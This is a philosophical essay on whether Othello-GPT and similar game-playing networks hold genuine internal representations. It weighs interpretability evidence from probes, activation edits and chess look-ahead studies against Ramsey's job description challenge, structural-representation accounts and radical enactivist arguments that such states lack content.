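Ramsey took his standard from everyday representations such as maps and words, which are about something, can be wrong, and do what they do partly because of what they are about. A map has these features because people read it, but a network has no inner reader, so a theory has to show in mechanical terms how a network's state could have these features. A theory of content is not enough to show this. Millikan's, for example, implies that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to prepare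 the body for them. Morgan, following Ramsey, sees no more reason to call this representation than to call filtering blood representation.

Receptors are the standard example of states that fail the challenge. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, takes his account of them from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Roughly, a state $V$ indicates a condition $T$ if

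$P(T \mid V) > P(T)$,

and it is a receptor if the system contains it because it indicates $T$. The metal strip in a thermostat fits this definition, but so does the firing pin of a gun. When the pin touches the cartridge, somebody has probably pulled the trigger, and guns have firing pins for just that reason. If receptors were representations, almost anything that responds reliably to its surroundings would contain some, and the word would add nothing to a mechanical explanation.

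Ramsey thought that most of the states connectionists call representations are receptors. He made an exception for inner models that share the structure of what they stand for, which he found mainly in older, symbolic theories of the mind. A defender of the third premise therefore needs to show that the board state in Othello-GPT is more like a map than a thermostat's strip.

### Correspondence and exploitation

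Two things share a structure, in the relevant sense, if there is a structural correspondence between them. Let $m$ be a one-to-one mapping from the parts of an internal state to the parts of a target. It is a structural correspondence if some relation $R$ among the internal parts and some relation $R^*$ among the target's parts satisfy

$R(a,b) \Rightarrow R^*(m(a), m(b))$

for all internal parts $a$ and $b$. On an ordinary map the parts are dots, $R$ might be "is to the left of", and $R^*$ would then be "is west of".

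Correspondences like this are too common to make anything a representation. There are about $10^{89}$ ways to pair 64 pebbles in a jar with the 64 squares of an Othello board. With any of these pairings, the jar corresponds to the board if we call two pebbles "linked" when their squares are next to each other. Ruling out invented relations like "linked" doesn't help much, since three pebbles ordered by weight still correspond to three kings ordered by date of birth.

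In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and the matching relation in the target must matter to what the system does. Facchin reports Shea's hypothetical example of a correspondence that nothing exploits, in which vervet monkeys have three alarm calls for three predators, with higher-pitched calls for taller predators. Pitch corresponds to height, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare pitches.

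A thermostat's strip gets longer as the room gets hotter, so "longer than" corresponds to "hotter than". But the thermostat doesn't depend on this correspondence. If an engineer scrambled the lengths, so that the strip was longest at a middling temperature, and rewired the thermostat so that each length still triggered the right response, it would work as well as before. Somebody who measures distances on a map to find the shortest route does rely on how the dots are arranged.

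### One board or 64 indicators?

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski built these ideas into an answer to Ramsey. On his account, which Facchin considers the most demanding available, a state works as a representation of a target if

1. it is structurally similar to the target,
2. the system exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards the target,
3. the state can be decoupled from the target, and
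4. the system can detect when the state is in error.

Gładziejewski took the conditions from ordinary maps, so he argues by analogy that a state works as a representation if it works the way a map does.

Othello-GPT easily meets the first condition, since its activations have a code for each square of the board, but the jar of pebbles also meets this condition.

The edits to single squares bear on the second condition. They show that the board state guides the choice of move. They also show that success depends on the accuracy of that state, since a network that followed the edited board in the d3 example would put two illegal moves among its top four. Millière and Buckner conclude that Othello-GPT appears to be a paradigm case of a world model in the minimal sense, because it has learned to exploit a correspondence with the board.

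That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the edits show. An edit to one square shows that the network is sensitive to what that square's code indicates, but Shea's condition concerns relations among the codes. Facchin points out that a collection of representations need not represent anything as a whole. For example, putting a map of Sydney above a map of Rome does not make a single map that wrongly places Sydney north of Rome. Othello-GPT might likewise contain 64 separate indicators rather than one map.

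The network's predictions on impossible boards show that it combines the states of the squares, but a railway signal box can do something similar. Each section of track has a relay that indicates whether a train is there, and the wiring allows a route only if the right sections are clear. The layout of the track is built into the wiring, and the arrangement of the relays in their cabinet makes no difference.

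The evidence so far suggests that Othello-GPT works more like the signal box. The student researchers found that most arrangements of discs that make a move legal have their own detector. The relation "in the same line as" therefore seems to be stored in the connections of many separate units, each of which reads a few particular squares. If somebody swapped the codes for two distant squares and rewired the units that write and read them, the network should play as before. No such experiment has settled the matter, and the network may make some use of how the codes are arranged. Chawla and colleagues' experiment with shuffled tokens suggests that this arrangement does not depend on how the squares are named, but it could still be a by-product of neighbouring discs often having the same colour.

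Relations among internal states can also take the form of transitions. In a later article, Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, separates maps from what he calls structural simulations, an idea he traces to the philosopher Robert Cummins. A simulation takes an internal state $s$ and an input $i$ to a new state

$o = f(i, s)$

in a way that mirrors a change in the target. If $s$ stands for a shop's stock, $i$ for the goods sold and $f$ is subtraction, then $o$ stands for the stock that remains. Othello-GPT does not work like this from move to move, because it computes the board afresh from the whole list each time. The taxi network trained on random routes comes closer, because a turn usually takes it from the code for one intersection to the code for the correct next one. Which code follows which mirrors which street leads where, and the network needs this to keep track of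 the taxi. It is a better example of an exploited relation than anything yet found in Othello-GPT.

### Does a better match bring more success?

A map is generally more useful the more closely it resembles the terrain. If a network exploits a correspondence, it should perform better when that correspondence is closer. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues tested this in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), using Rubik's cubes of two sizes. Their transformers received the colours of a scrambled cube and had to produce the moves that solve it. The input did not include the states between moves.

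Gupta and colleagues trained 41 networks for each size of cube, varying only the amount of state prediction. Some of the networks first learned state prediction, which meant predicting the colour of every square after a series of random moves. All of them then learned to predict the moves of shortest solutions, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded only sequences that solved the cube. The researchers measured the quality of each network's world model by how accurately linear probes could read the cube's state from it, and correlated this with the improvement from reinforcement learning.

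| | 2×2×2 cube | 3×3×3 cube |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with no state prediction, before / after reinforcement learning (%) | 0.01 / 0.01 | 12.1 / 18.5 |
| Solved with the most state prediction, before / after (%) | 12.9 / 37.7 | 38.3 / 44.4 |
| Correlation of probe accuracy with improvement, all 41 networks | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| The same without the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy | 0.94 | 0.84 |

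For the larger cube, the link with improvement depends heavily on leaving out seven networks. Gupta and colleagues explain that these networks could solve only a few easy cubes, so they had a lot of room to improve however good their world models were. The correlation between probe accuracy and the share of cubes solved was much stronger, at 0.96 before reinforcement learning and 0.98 after.

Gupta and colleagues also edited the networks' activations, replacing the encoded colours of every square with those of another cube that was equally far from solved but required different moves. Networks trained on state prediction were more likely to choose a good move for the substituted cube, so they seem to have relied more on the cube state encoded in their activations.

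These results are consistent with exploitation, but they do not rule out other explanations. More state prediction also means more training, which could help in other ways. When the researchers split a fixed amount of data between state prediction and move prediction, the networks did best with only about an eighth devoted to state prediction, because a network also has to learn to use the state. The researchers also taught these networks the state directly, whereas Othello-GPT developed its representation of the board without being taught it. A cleaner test would be to take one trained Othello network, gradually degrade its representation of the board, and count the illegal moves.

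### Acting on what is absent

Gładziejewski distinguishes two grades of decoupling. A state is weakly decoupled from its target if no causal chain runs from the target to both the state and the part of the system that uses it. It is strongly decoupled if the whole system has no causal contact with the target.

Taken literally, even the strong grade of the condition is easy for Othello-GPT to meet, because the moves determine both the final position and the network's activations, and neither of these causes the other. But the condition is meant to capture abilities like using a map to plan a trip to a city one has never been near. The equivalent for Othello-GPT would be to work out positions that no moves have yet produced and use them to choose a move.

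Millière and Buckner find no evidence that the Othello network looks ahead. They think its use of the board could be a sophisticated learned policy, which maps a position to a move without trying out possible moves. Looking ahead would not lower the loss of the version trained on random games, because a random next move doesn't depend on where the game could lead. If an Othello network does look ahead, it is more likely to be one trained on expert games.

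*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence that a chess network looks ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. They used only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate activation for each of the 64 squares.

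They chose 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To see why the knight move is good, a player has to think of a rook on h4, where there is no rook yet.

In the first experiment, which used activation patching, the researchers changed a position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. At the tenth layer, copying the activation for the square of the *third* move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any square not involved in the first or third move, or in the change itself, averaged 0.55.

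They then looked for how this information reaches the choice of the first move. One attention head in the twelfth layer often passed information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Zeroing that one connection, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

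Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land from the square $t_1$ of the first:

$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\,(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c)$

Here $h_y$ is the activation for square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe scores pairs of squares by how their activations relate. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

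Together, the three results are strong evidence that the network uses information about a position that does not exist yet, which is decoupling in the relevant sense. Some of its attention heads also connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the square of the third move, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. The network therefore uses relations among squares too, although its designers supplied some of them, since the input for each square specifies which others a piece could reach from it.

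Later work extends and limits the finding. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, and concluded that look-ahead works normally there but is overridden by learned priors.

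None of this shows that next-move prediction produces such an ability. Leela receives the board itself instead of a list of moves, and it learned from the results of an earlier program's explicit look-ahead search. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention a case closer to sequence prediction. When the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a poem, features for a rhyming word become active before it writes the line that ends with that word. The absent thing in this case is a later piece of the model's own text rather than a state of the world.

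### Noticing a mistake

Othello-GPT's board state can be wrong, but Gładziejewski's fourth condition also requires that the system itself be able to detect the error, as travellers do when they keep getting lost using a map. Othello-GPT gets no such feedback. After training, its weights are fixed, and it receives no signal when it predicts an illegal move. Errors did change the weights during training, but the training algorithm measured those errors, not the network.

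Later layers can undo an experimenter's edit to the board state, and they sometimes fix wrong colours produced by rough rules in earlier layers. The network could do this without detecting an error, because later layers still have access to the moves and can add better information. To meet the error-detection condition, the network would need a signal that the board state conflicts with other evidence, and experiments so far have not looked for one. Some philosophers think the condition is unnecessary, but Facchin keeps it because it protects the account from trivial counterexamples.

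### A smoke alarm that meets all four conditions

Facchin argues that meeting all four conditions does not make something a representation, because receptors can meet them too. Receptors easily meet the first, as the thermostat's strip shows. For the second, he accepts that the lengths of the strip could be scrambled without harm, but argues that its states must follow one another in the same order, and at the same intervals, as the temperatures they indicate. Otherwise the strip is in the wrong state at some moment and the thermostat malfunctions. He concludes that every system that relies on a receptor exploits at least this correspondence in time.

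He turns to simple robots to discuss decoupling and error. One pushes cubes around an arena and has sensors only on its sides. It keeps pushing a cube while the sensors register nothing, so sensors that are not in contact with the cube control what happens to the cube. Another spins to look for a target it cannot see, driven by noise that one of its receptors feeds back to itself. A third compares its actual sensory state with the state predicted from its other senses, and the mismatch drives its motors. The third robot meets the fourth condition better than Othello-GPT does.

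Facchin's last example is a smoke alarm in a building where fires also produce heavy fumes. The fumes stay near the floor, out of reach of the detector on the ceiling, and remain after the fire is out. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the detector is active and then keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the capacitor indicates the fumes without any contact with them. A timer and a heat sensor can switch the alarm off if there was no fire. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, but in Facchin's view it is only a battery that keeps an alarm ringing.

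Some of these cases are weaker than others. Facchin acknowledges that the correspondence in time follows automatically if the strip is in the right state at each moment. Nothing in the thermostat compares earlier states with later ones, so by Shea's standard the thermostat does not exploit the correspondence. The cube-pushing robot's side sensors would be in the same state if it were pushing nothing, so they hardly stand in for the cube.

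The capacitor is harder to dismiss. Its charge falls through a series of levels while the fumes disperse, and the alarm stops at the right time only because the two processes match. By Cummins's formula, it is a small simulation. A defender of structural representations could accept that it represents the fumes. Calling it a battery explains why the alarm keeps ringing, but not why the engineer chose a capacitor of that size. Bechtel defended representation in Watt's governor in much the same way.

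Accepting such cases weakens the link between having representations and having a mind. Morgan, who also finds no real difference between receptors and structural representations, concludes that structural representations may be genuine but are not distinctively mental, because even plants have them. On Morgan's view, inner models seem mental because people use them offline, to remember and imagine. Othello-GPT could then represent the board without having anything that an anti-representationalist about minds needs to deny. The important evidence would be evidence of looking ahead, which Leela has and Othello-GPT lacks.

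The board state differs from the capacitor in a way the four conditions leave out. The capacitor's charge has one effect, but the code for a disc on d5 can rule out one move and allow two others, and its effects change with the discs around it. Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning showed that an Othello network can also use its information about colours for a task outside its original training, predicting which side has more discs. Everyday maps are flexible in this way too, since one map serves many journeys. If such flexibility is part of the job of a representation, Othello-GPT does that part better than a smoke alarm, though the signal box shows that context-dependent effects are not enough to make something a representation.

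### From criteria to tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for experimenters to use in deciding whether a pattern of activation represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes and interventions test the first two criteria.

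Millière and Buckner describe a test of the third. When a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the experimenter checks whether a probe decodes the subject as plural. If it does, the experimenter edits the activation so that the probe decodes the subject as singular, and changes nothing else. If the model now produces the right verb, misrepresentation probably caused the mistake. They stress that this works only if an independent theory has already established what the activation is supposed to indicate.

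Two papers treat the third criterion as unnecessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it on the grounds that a list meant to diagnose representation does not need it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein call it redundant for their purposes, because their test of use already checks whether the model's answers get worse as the belief becomes less accurate.

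The test of misrepresentation is worth keeping for game-playing networks because it distinguishes illegal moves caused by a wrong representation of the board from those caused by misuse of a correct one. Beckmann and colleagues ran something close to this test on the taxi network. Supplying the correct position after every turn made the network only somewhat more successful under heavy detours, so a wrong position explains some of the failures but not most of them. In Othello, the illegal moves that follow a pass would be good cases for the same test, because a probe could show whether the network has confused "mine" with "yours".

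A thermostat seems to satisfy Harding's criteria, which were not designed to answer Ramsey. Its bimetallic strip carries information about the room's temperature, the thermostat uses that information, and a candle held under the strip would make it misrepresent the temperature. A network can meet the same three criteria by passing the probing experiments, the intervention experiments and a check for errors, and Ramsey could still call its states receptors.

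Goldstein and Levinstein use a longer list of conditions, taken from the main theories of representation. Internal states must carry information, cause behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Othello-GPT is their main example for the first two. They think it is not enough for the third, because the rules of Othello are much like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. They rely more on work by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The transformers' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, in the geometric pattern that theory predicts.

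The evidence offered for the fourth condition comes from language models, not from Othello networks. In one experiment, GPT-3 was given grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples labelled by the direction of the 1. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, it could also label southerly and westerly ones. The experiment measured only the model's answers, but it tests the use of relations more directly than editing a single square does, because the model could infer where "south" belonged only from how "south" relates to "north". A similar test for Othello would give a network new names for a few squares and check whether it could infer the rest.

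For the fifth condition, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution selects traits that increase fitness. This would give the board state a function, and therefore a standard by which it could be wrong. Hutto and Myin deny that any function of this kind yields content.

Goldstein and Levinstein grant that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree, and claim only that language models meet them to a higher degree. That is also a reasonable reading of the evidence on Othello-GPT, but it loses the sharp distinction Ramsey wanted between representations and mere links in a causal chain.

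## Can an enactivist accept the findings and still deny content?

Even if Othello-GPT's board state did everything a map does, Hutto and Myin could deny that it has content, since radical enactivism allows any amount of inner structure. Applied to the Othello experiments, their reasoning looks like this:

1. A state has content only if it can be correct or incorrect.
2. Neither covariation with the board nor an effect on the moves makes a state correct or incorrect.
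3. The probes show covariation with the board, the edits show an effect on the moves, and the experiments show nothing more.
4. The decoded board states are therefore structure without content.

The premises support only the claim that the experiments give no evidence of content, because the board states might get content from something the experiments did not measure. To conclude that the states have no content, Hutto and Myin have to exclude the other possible sources, and the obvious one is training.

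### Covariation and error

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts the premise about correctness, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that Hutto and Myin combine two demands. One is that a state can be true or false, and the other is that it presents its object in a particular way, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" present Venus in different ways. A theory could meet the first demand without the second.

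Covariation doesn't meet even the first requirement. Suppose that in 99 out of 100 games where the code for "mine" on E6 appears, the disc there belongs to the player to move, and in the other game it belongs to the opponent, perhaps after a pass. Anyone who knows the rules would call that last case a mistake, but the two frequencies don't make it one. The code could equally mean "mine, or the opponent's after that kind of pass", and then it would be right every time.

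Editing the activations doesn't help show that a code has content, because it shows only what the code does, not what it is supposed to do. When an experimenter changes the code for d5 to white, the network favours different moves, and it would do so whether or not the new code counted as a false statement about d5. A richer correspondence between the activations and the board doesn't help either, since Hutto and Myin hold that structural correspondences have no built-in standards of correctness, however many squares they cover.

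### Training as a source of function

The premise that the experiments show nothing more holds for the probes and the edits. But researchers also know how Othello-GPT came to have its board state, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that this history can supply the missing standard.

One way to investigate whether the vectors inside a language model can refer to anything outside language is to start with a standard theory of biological function, on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait has persisted. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because past hearts pumped, so a heart that thumps without pumping has failed. Similarly, neurons in the primary visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for responding to edges. If one fires when there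 is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. On this theory, an internal state has content if it carries information about something, was selected for carrying that information, and guides the system's behaviour accordingly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument about chatbots relies on later training that rewards accurate answers, as Williams's does. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that reference to the world is the relevant kind of grounding but maintains that the grounding problem is still unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about networks trained only to predict, and Othello-GPT is their leading example. A network can either memorize sequences or keep track of the hidden factors that produce them. There are far more possible sequences than states, so keeping track takes fewer parameters, and training favours it. In Othello-GPT,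 the codes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" emerged because they made its predictions of legal moves more accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the codes acquired the function of carrying information about the board.

The position after Black opens with d3 shows how this selection could work. White can play c3, c5 or e3, and a random game continues with each of them a third of the time. A network that gives each move a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10. Suppose that another network's board state wrongly has d5 as white. It gives c5 a probability of 1 per cent and divides the rest equally among c3, d2, e3 and f3, the moves that would be legal if d5 were white. Its average loss is

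$\tfrac{2}{3}(-\log 0.2475) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-\log 0.01) \approx 2.47$.

Training will then change the weights that produced the wrong code, although no term in the loss refers to d5.

### Tracking the board or producing legal moves?

Although the loss depends only on predicted moves, training could still have selected the codes for tracking the board as well as for producing legal moves. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, yet the function of a heart is to pump blood, because that is how hearts help animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, tracking the board is how the codes help Othello-GPT predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière call prediction the network's proximate function and tracking the board an ultimate one. The codes can have both functions, though the labels fit Othello-GPT awkwardly because tracking the board is a means to prediction there, not the other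 way round.

A more serious alternative is that the codes' function is to indicate which moves are legal, not where the discs are. These functions differ because different boards can allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuned networks often recovered only enough of the board to determine the legal moves, so this alternative may describe them better. It fits the middle layers of Othello-GPT less well, because probes there read nearly every square correctly, including squares that don't affect the next move, and later layers compute the legal moves from these codes.

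When a disc doesn't affect which moves are legal, a mistake about it doesn't make the network's prediction worse at that point in the game. The code for the disc still has its function, because training shaped it over millions of games, and the disc mattered in many of them. Likewise, a smoke alarm has the function of detecting smoke even when nobody is home.

The function also depends on the training objective. A reader commenting on *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world* predicted that networks trained to win would eventually ignore any parts of the board that didn't affect the reward. If so, a network that plays better could have less content about the board than one that merely plays legally.

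One ambiguity remains, because no training game could settle whether the code for E6 is about a disc or about the list of moves, which either leaves E6 in the mover's colour or doesn't. The state that makes a frog snap at flies is similarly ambiguous, since it might be about food or about small dark things. A frog can meet a small dark thing that isn't food, but in Othello the moves fix the board, so the code is correct in exactly the same games on either reading. The ambiguity therefore matters to the demand that the code present the board in a particular way, but it doesn't affect whether the code is right or wrong in a given game.

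### An untrained twin

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd consequence of their theory. Suppose someone fills a new network with random weights that happen to match a trained language model's exactly. The two networks give the same answers. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, however, the new network's states have no content because it has no history of selection, though even brief further training could begin to supply some.

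A network that had the same weights as Othello-GPT by chance, without training, would pass every probing test that Othello-GPT passes, and its moves would change in the same way after every edit. So if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, no experiment on the activations can establish content by itself, which is most of what an enactivist needs from the premise about the experiments. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid the conclusion that Othello-GPT's states have no content only because everyone knows that it was trained.

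Hutto and Myin point out that content based on history explains why a system has a state, but not how the state produces behaviour. The twin shows this limit, because it chooses the same move as Othello-GPT by the same steps without having been trained. The training history explains why Othello-GPT has a board state at all, whereas the twin has one by luck.

### Targets without truth

Hutto and Myin had already taken selection into account in their 2013 book. As Mann and Pain show, the book allows that basic minds have states that are reliably caused by external features, produce certain effects, and were selected by evolution for doing both. Hutto and Myin deny that this gives such a state the function of "saying" that things are a certain way. Its function may only be to guide the system's responses to particular things.

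Hutto and Myin say such states have ur-intentionality, a basic kind of directedness. Philosophers traditionally explain how a thought can be directed at something by giving it a content, but Hutto and Myin hold that a state can be directed at something without having content. On their view, selection gives the frog's snapping a target, which the frog can hit or miss, but no inner state describes that target. Their theory, teleosemiotics, keeps the selectionist theory of function but drops its claim to explain meaning. They write that "Biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy." A heart that stops pumping, for example, fails at its function without being false or inaccurate.

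Hutto and Myin's position carries over fairly easily to trained networks, because they count learning as well as evolution among the processes that coordinate inner states with the world. They could say that training directed the codes at the discs, and that when the network makes an illegal move, its response fails but nothing inside it is false.

They defended this view in an exchange with the neuroscientist Eric Thomson about birdsong. A young songbird listens to an adult and may then go months without singing before it begins to babble. It compares its own output with what it heard and gradually comes to match the adult's song. A bird that has gone deaf never learns the song. Thomson asked how anyone could explain this without a stored representation of the song that the bird uses to measure its errors. Myin answered that listening changes the bird's brain in ways that correspond to the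 song and affect later learning, and that the explanation needs no more than this. He called this "specificity without specification", a phrase he borrowed from Ludger van Dijk. The changes are specific to one song, but they don't specify it as a description or a score would.

Hutto and Myin also draw on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who compares a single neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who handles Chinese symbols by following rules without knowing what they mean. A neuron responds to the chemicals that reach it, and its activity matches distant events only because evolution has coordinated the two. Cao thinks the real users of meaningful information are whole organisms. Hutto and Myin extend her conclusion about neurons to all neural activity. Her conclusion applies at least as well to the units of Othello-GPT, since each one only adds up numbers and passes on the result. But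 it doesn't follow that a larger system made of such parts lacks content, just as the messages in the Chinese room can be true or false even though the man doesn't understand them.

Mann and Pain's reply is better, because it explains how selection could produce truth conditions and not just success and failure. Hutto and Myin argue as if a theory of content had to be built from correlation plus function. Millikan's theory, the source of Chemero's definition, starts instead with a sender and a receiver adapted to each other. Each signal is supposed to match whatever condition would let the receiver do its job. A honeybee's dance, for example, varies with the location of food. Other bees fly where the dance directs them, and they find food only if it is there. Because a rule connects dances with locations, even a dance no bee has performed before has a location it ought to match.

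In Othello-GPT, the earlier layers are the sender and the later layers the receiver. Let $m$ be the rule that matches patterns of codes $s$ with boards. If the later layers can do their job only when the codes match the actual board $b$, then

$s$ is correct if and only if $m(s) = b$.

This condition applies to boards that never came up in training. It also distinguishes error from malfunction, which the comparison with the heart obscures. When a heart fails, it or something connected to it is malfunctioning. After an experimenter edits the code for d5, the network favours illegal moves even though every later layer works exactly as before. The only thing wrong is that the codes no longer match the board.

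Hutto and Myin can answer that this is still a failure to correspond, not a falsehood. They can also insist on a particular description, but Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory was never meant to provide one and doesn't need to. A road map that shows a bridge in the wrong place is inaccurate even if nobody can say whether its symbol means "bridge" or "place to cross the river".

Training therefore seems to give Othello-GPT's internal board state a condition it can fail to meet, and that failure can fully explain why the network makes an illegal move. This is enough for content in the modest sense that the state can be correct or incorrect. A stricter standard would also require a claim made under a particular description, but most of the inner representations that scientists posit would fail that standard too.

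### When nothing matters to the network

Many enactivists would object instead to the idea that a network can have standards at all. In their view, standards come from life. A bacterium has to keep taking in sugar to survive, so sugar is good for it, and moving towards sugar is the right thing for it to do. Nothing is good or bad for Othello-GPT. An illegal move doesn't harm it, and people chose the loss function that shaped its weights.

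In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to language models. They argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent, partly because it neither produces itself through its own activity nor generates its own goals. Birhane and McGann likewise treat language as something people do together. They hold that it involves being embodied, taking part and having something at stake, and that language models lack all three.

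Nothing matters to Othello-GPT, which is a good reason to deny that it has a point of view. It is a weaker reason to deny that its states can be correct, because nothing matters to a road map either, and a road map can be accurate. The map's accuracy depends on a purpose that people gave it, and one could say the same of a network whose training objective people chose. Hutto and Myin would say that the map's content derives from social practices. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a state has a function is a separate question from where it got that function. In a 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that having states with content doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

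A reader of the summary raised a harder problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière. People also tune the internal states of an industrial controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, until those states guide its behaviour successfully. If tuning by people is enough for content, the controller has content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't treat content as a sign of a mind, but the result would then matter less to anti-representationalists about minds.

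According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hutto and Myin think that an organism's basic dealings with its surroundings can be meaningful for it without reference, truth or accuracy. Saying that nothing has meaning for Othello-GPT in this sense therefore leaves open whether its board state is accurate. But it does affect whether Othello-GPT can have ur-intentionality, or basic directedness. If only living things can have it, then a history of selection is not enough, and Hutto and Myin would need to say what else organisms have. If selection through learning is enough, a program that predicts Othello moves has the same basic directedness as a frog.

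*Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents a related dilemma about language. Enactivists long held that linguistic competence requires sense-making, the meaningful perspective of a living being. Language models now show a good deal of that competence, so either they are sense-makers without living bodies or the competence never required sense-making. For board games, enactivists can easily accept the second option, since few people ever thought that playing legal Othello moves required being alive. But then they can no longer infer from a skill that whoever has it is making sense of a world.

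### Networks without symbols

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) reject representations for another reason, more to do with how networks compute. They trace talk of representations in deep learning to cognitivism, the view that thinking consists in manipulating symbols that stand for things in an external world. In a conventional computer, a programmer decides what each symbol stands for, but nobody does this for the hidden layers of a network. Beckmann and colleagues see no technical reason to suppose that the network has learned such symbols for itself.

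Proponents of "computational phenomenology" argue that nobody can break a network's operations down into steps performed on symbols. Engineers often take the activations from one layer, call them a representation of an image and use them for another task. But in the proponents' view, these activations correspond to a particular image rather than a general property, and they are representations for the engineer, not for the network. Their alternative is to describe networks with concepts drawn from the careful description of lived experience. People often can't say how they recognize a face, so a network's opacity shouldn't be surprising either. They offer this as only one possible framework.

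The Othello results count against part of this. The code for "E6 is mine" lies along the same direction across games, so it corresponds to a general property. When Nanda and colleagues edited such codes, the network's later layers responded as predicted, so the network itself uses the codes, not just engineers. The Sudoku network's codes for digits in rows, columns and boxes are similar.

The broader claim that networks don't run entirely on symbols is much easier to defend. Nobody has broken Othello-GPT down completely into symbolic steps, and the rules that the student researchers found were rough and overlapping. But a representation need not be a symbol in a program. Defenders of structural representation had maps in mind, and maps aren't symbols of that kind. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito's argument therefore works against a symbolic theory of Othello-GPT but does little to weaken the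 case for an inner map. Unlike Hutto and Myin's position, it depends on what researchers can find inside a network, so new findings can count against it.

### Could any finding count against radical enactivism?

Hutto and Myin seem able to redescribe any result. For example, they describe what a critic calls a stored song as a change in the brain that corresponds to a song.

Neumann (2023), in *The Hard Problem of Content and Why We Should Solve It*, nevertheless uses evidence to try to refute enactivists who deny content. She cites a study of babies too young to talk, aged six and twelve months. Just after seeing a picture for ten seconds, the babies preferred to look at a new one, but a day later they no longer did. If they had watched an experimenter take a mitten off a hand puppet just before seeing the picture, the preference could last a day. Neumann infers that the babies stored the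 puppet and the picture as related, that they must therefore have stored each *as* something, and that this amounts to content.

The inference is premature. If the two experiences left linked traces in the brain, reviving one trace could revive the other, whether or not either represented anything as a puppet or a picture. So Hutto and Myin can accept the study as easily as they accept the Othello edits.

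Whether this makes their position untestable depends on which claim they are making. Raleigh's *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science* distinguishes the claim that psychological explanations don't have to ascribe content to inner processes from the stronger claim that ascribing it is a confusion. Evidence bears on the weaker claim, because researchers can compare explanations with and without content. The stronger claim is about what content is. No experiment could refute it or the opposing claim that a selected correspondence is enough for content, because both sides expect the same results from probes and edits. Arguments can still count against either side, as Mann and Pain's argument does.

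The two explanations are hard to compare because Hutto and Myin can restate any representationalist claim without mentioning content. Where a representationalist says that the network's internal board state is false, they can say that it fails to correspond to what training selected it to correspond to. Both descriptions predict the same illegal moves. If they also explain those moves equally well, content is optional in Raleigh's sense, and we may either speak of it or not.

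Hutto and Myin deny that the dispute is only about words. They cite Gualtiero Piccinini's point that a system performs computations if it processes information in a way that doesn't depend on any particular physical medium. If brains are merely sensitive to information and don't process it in this way, a central assumption of cognitive science could be false. That would be an important result about brains, but the issue doesn't arise for Othello-GPT, because it is a computer program and the same activations could appear on different hardware.

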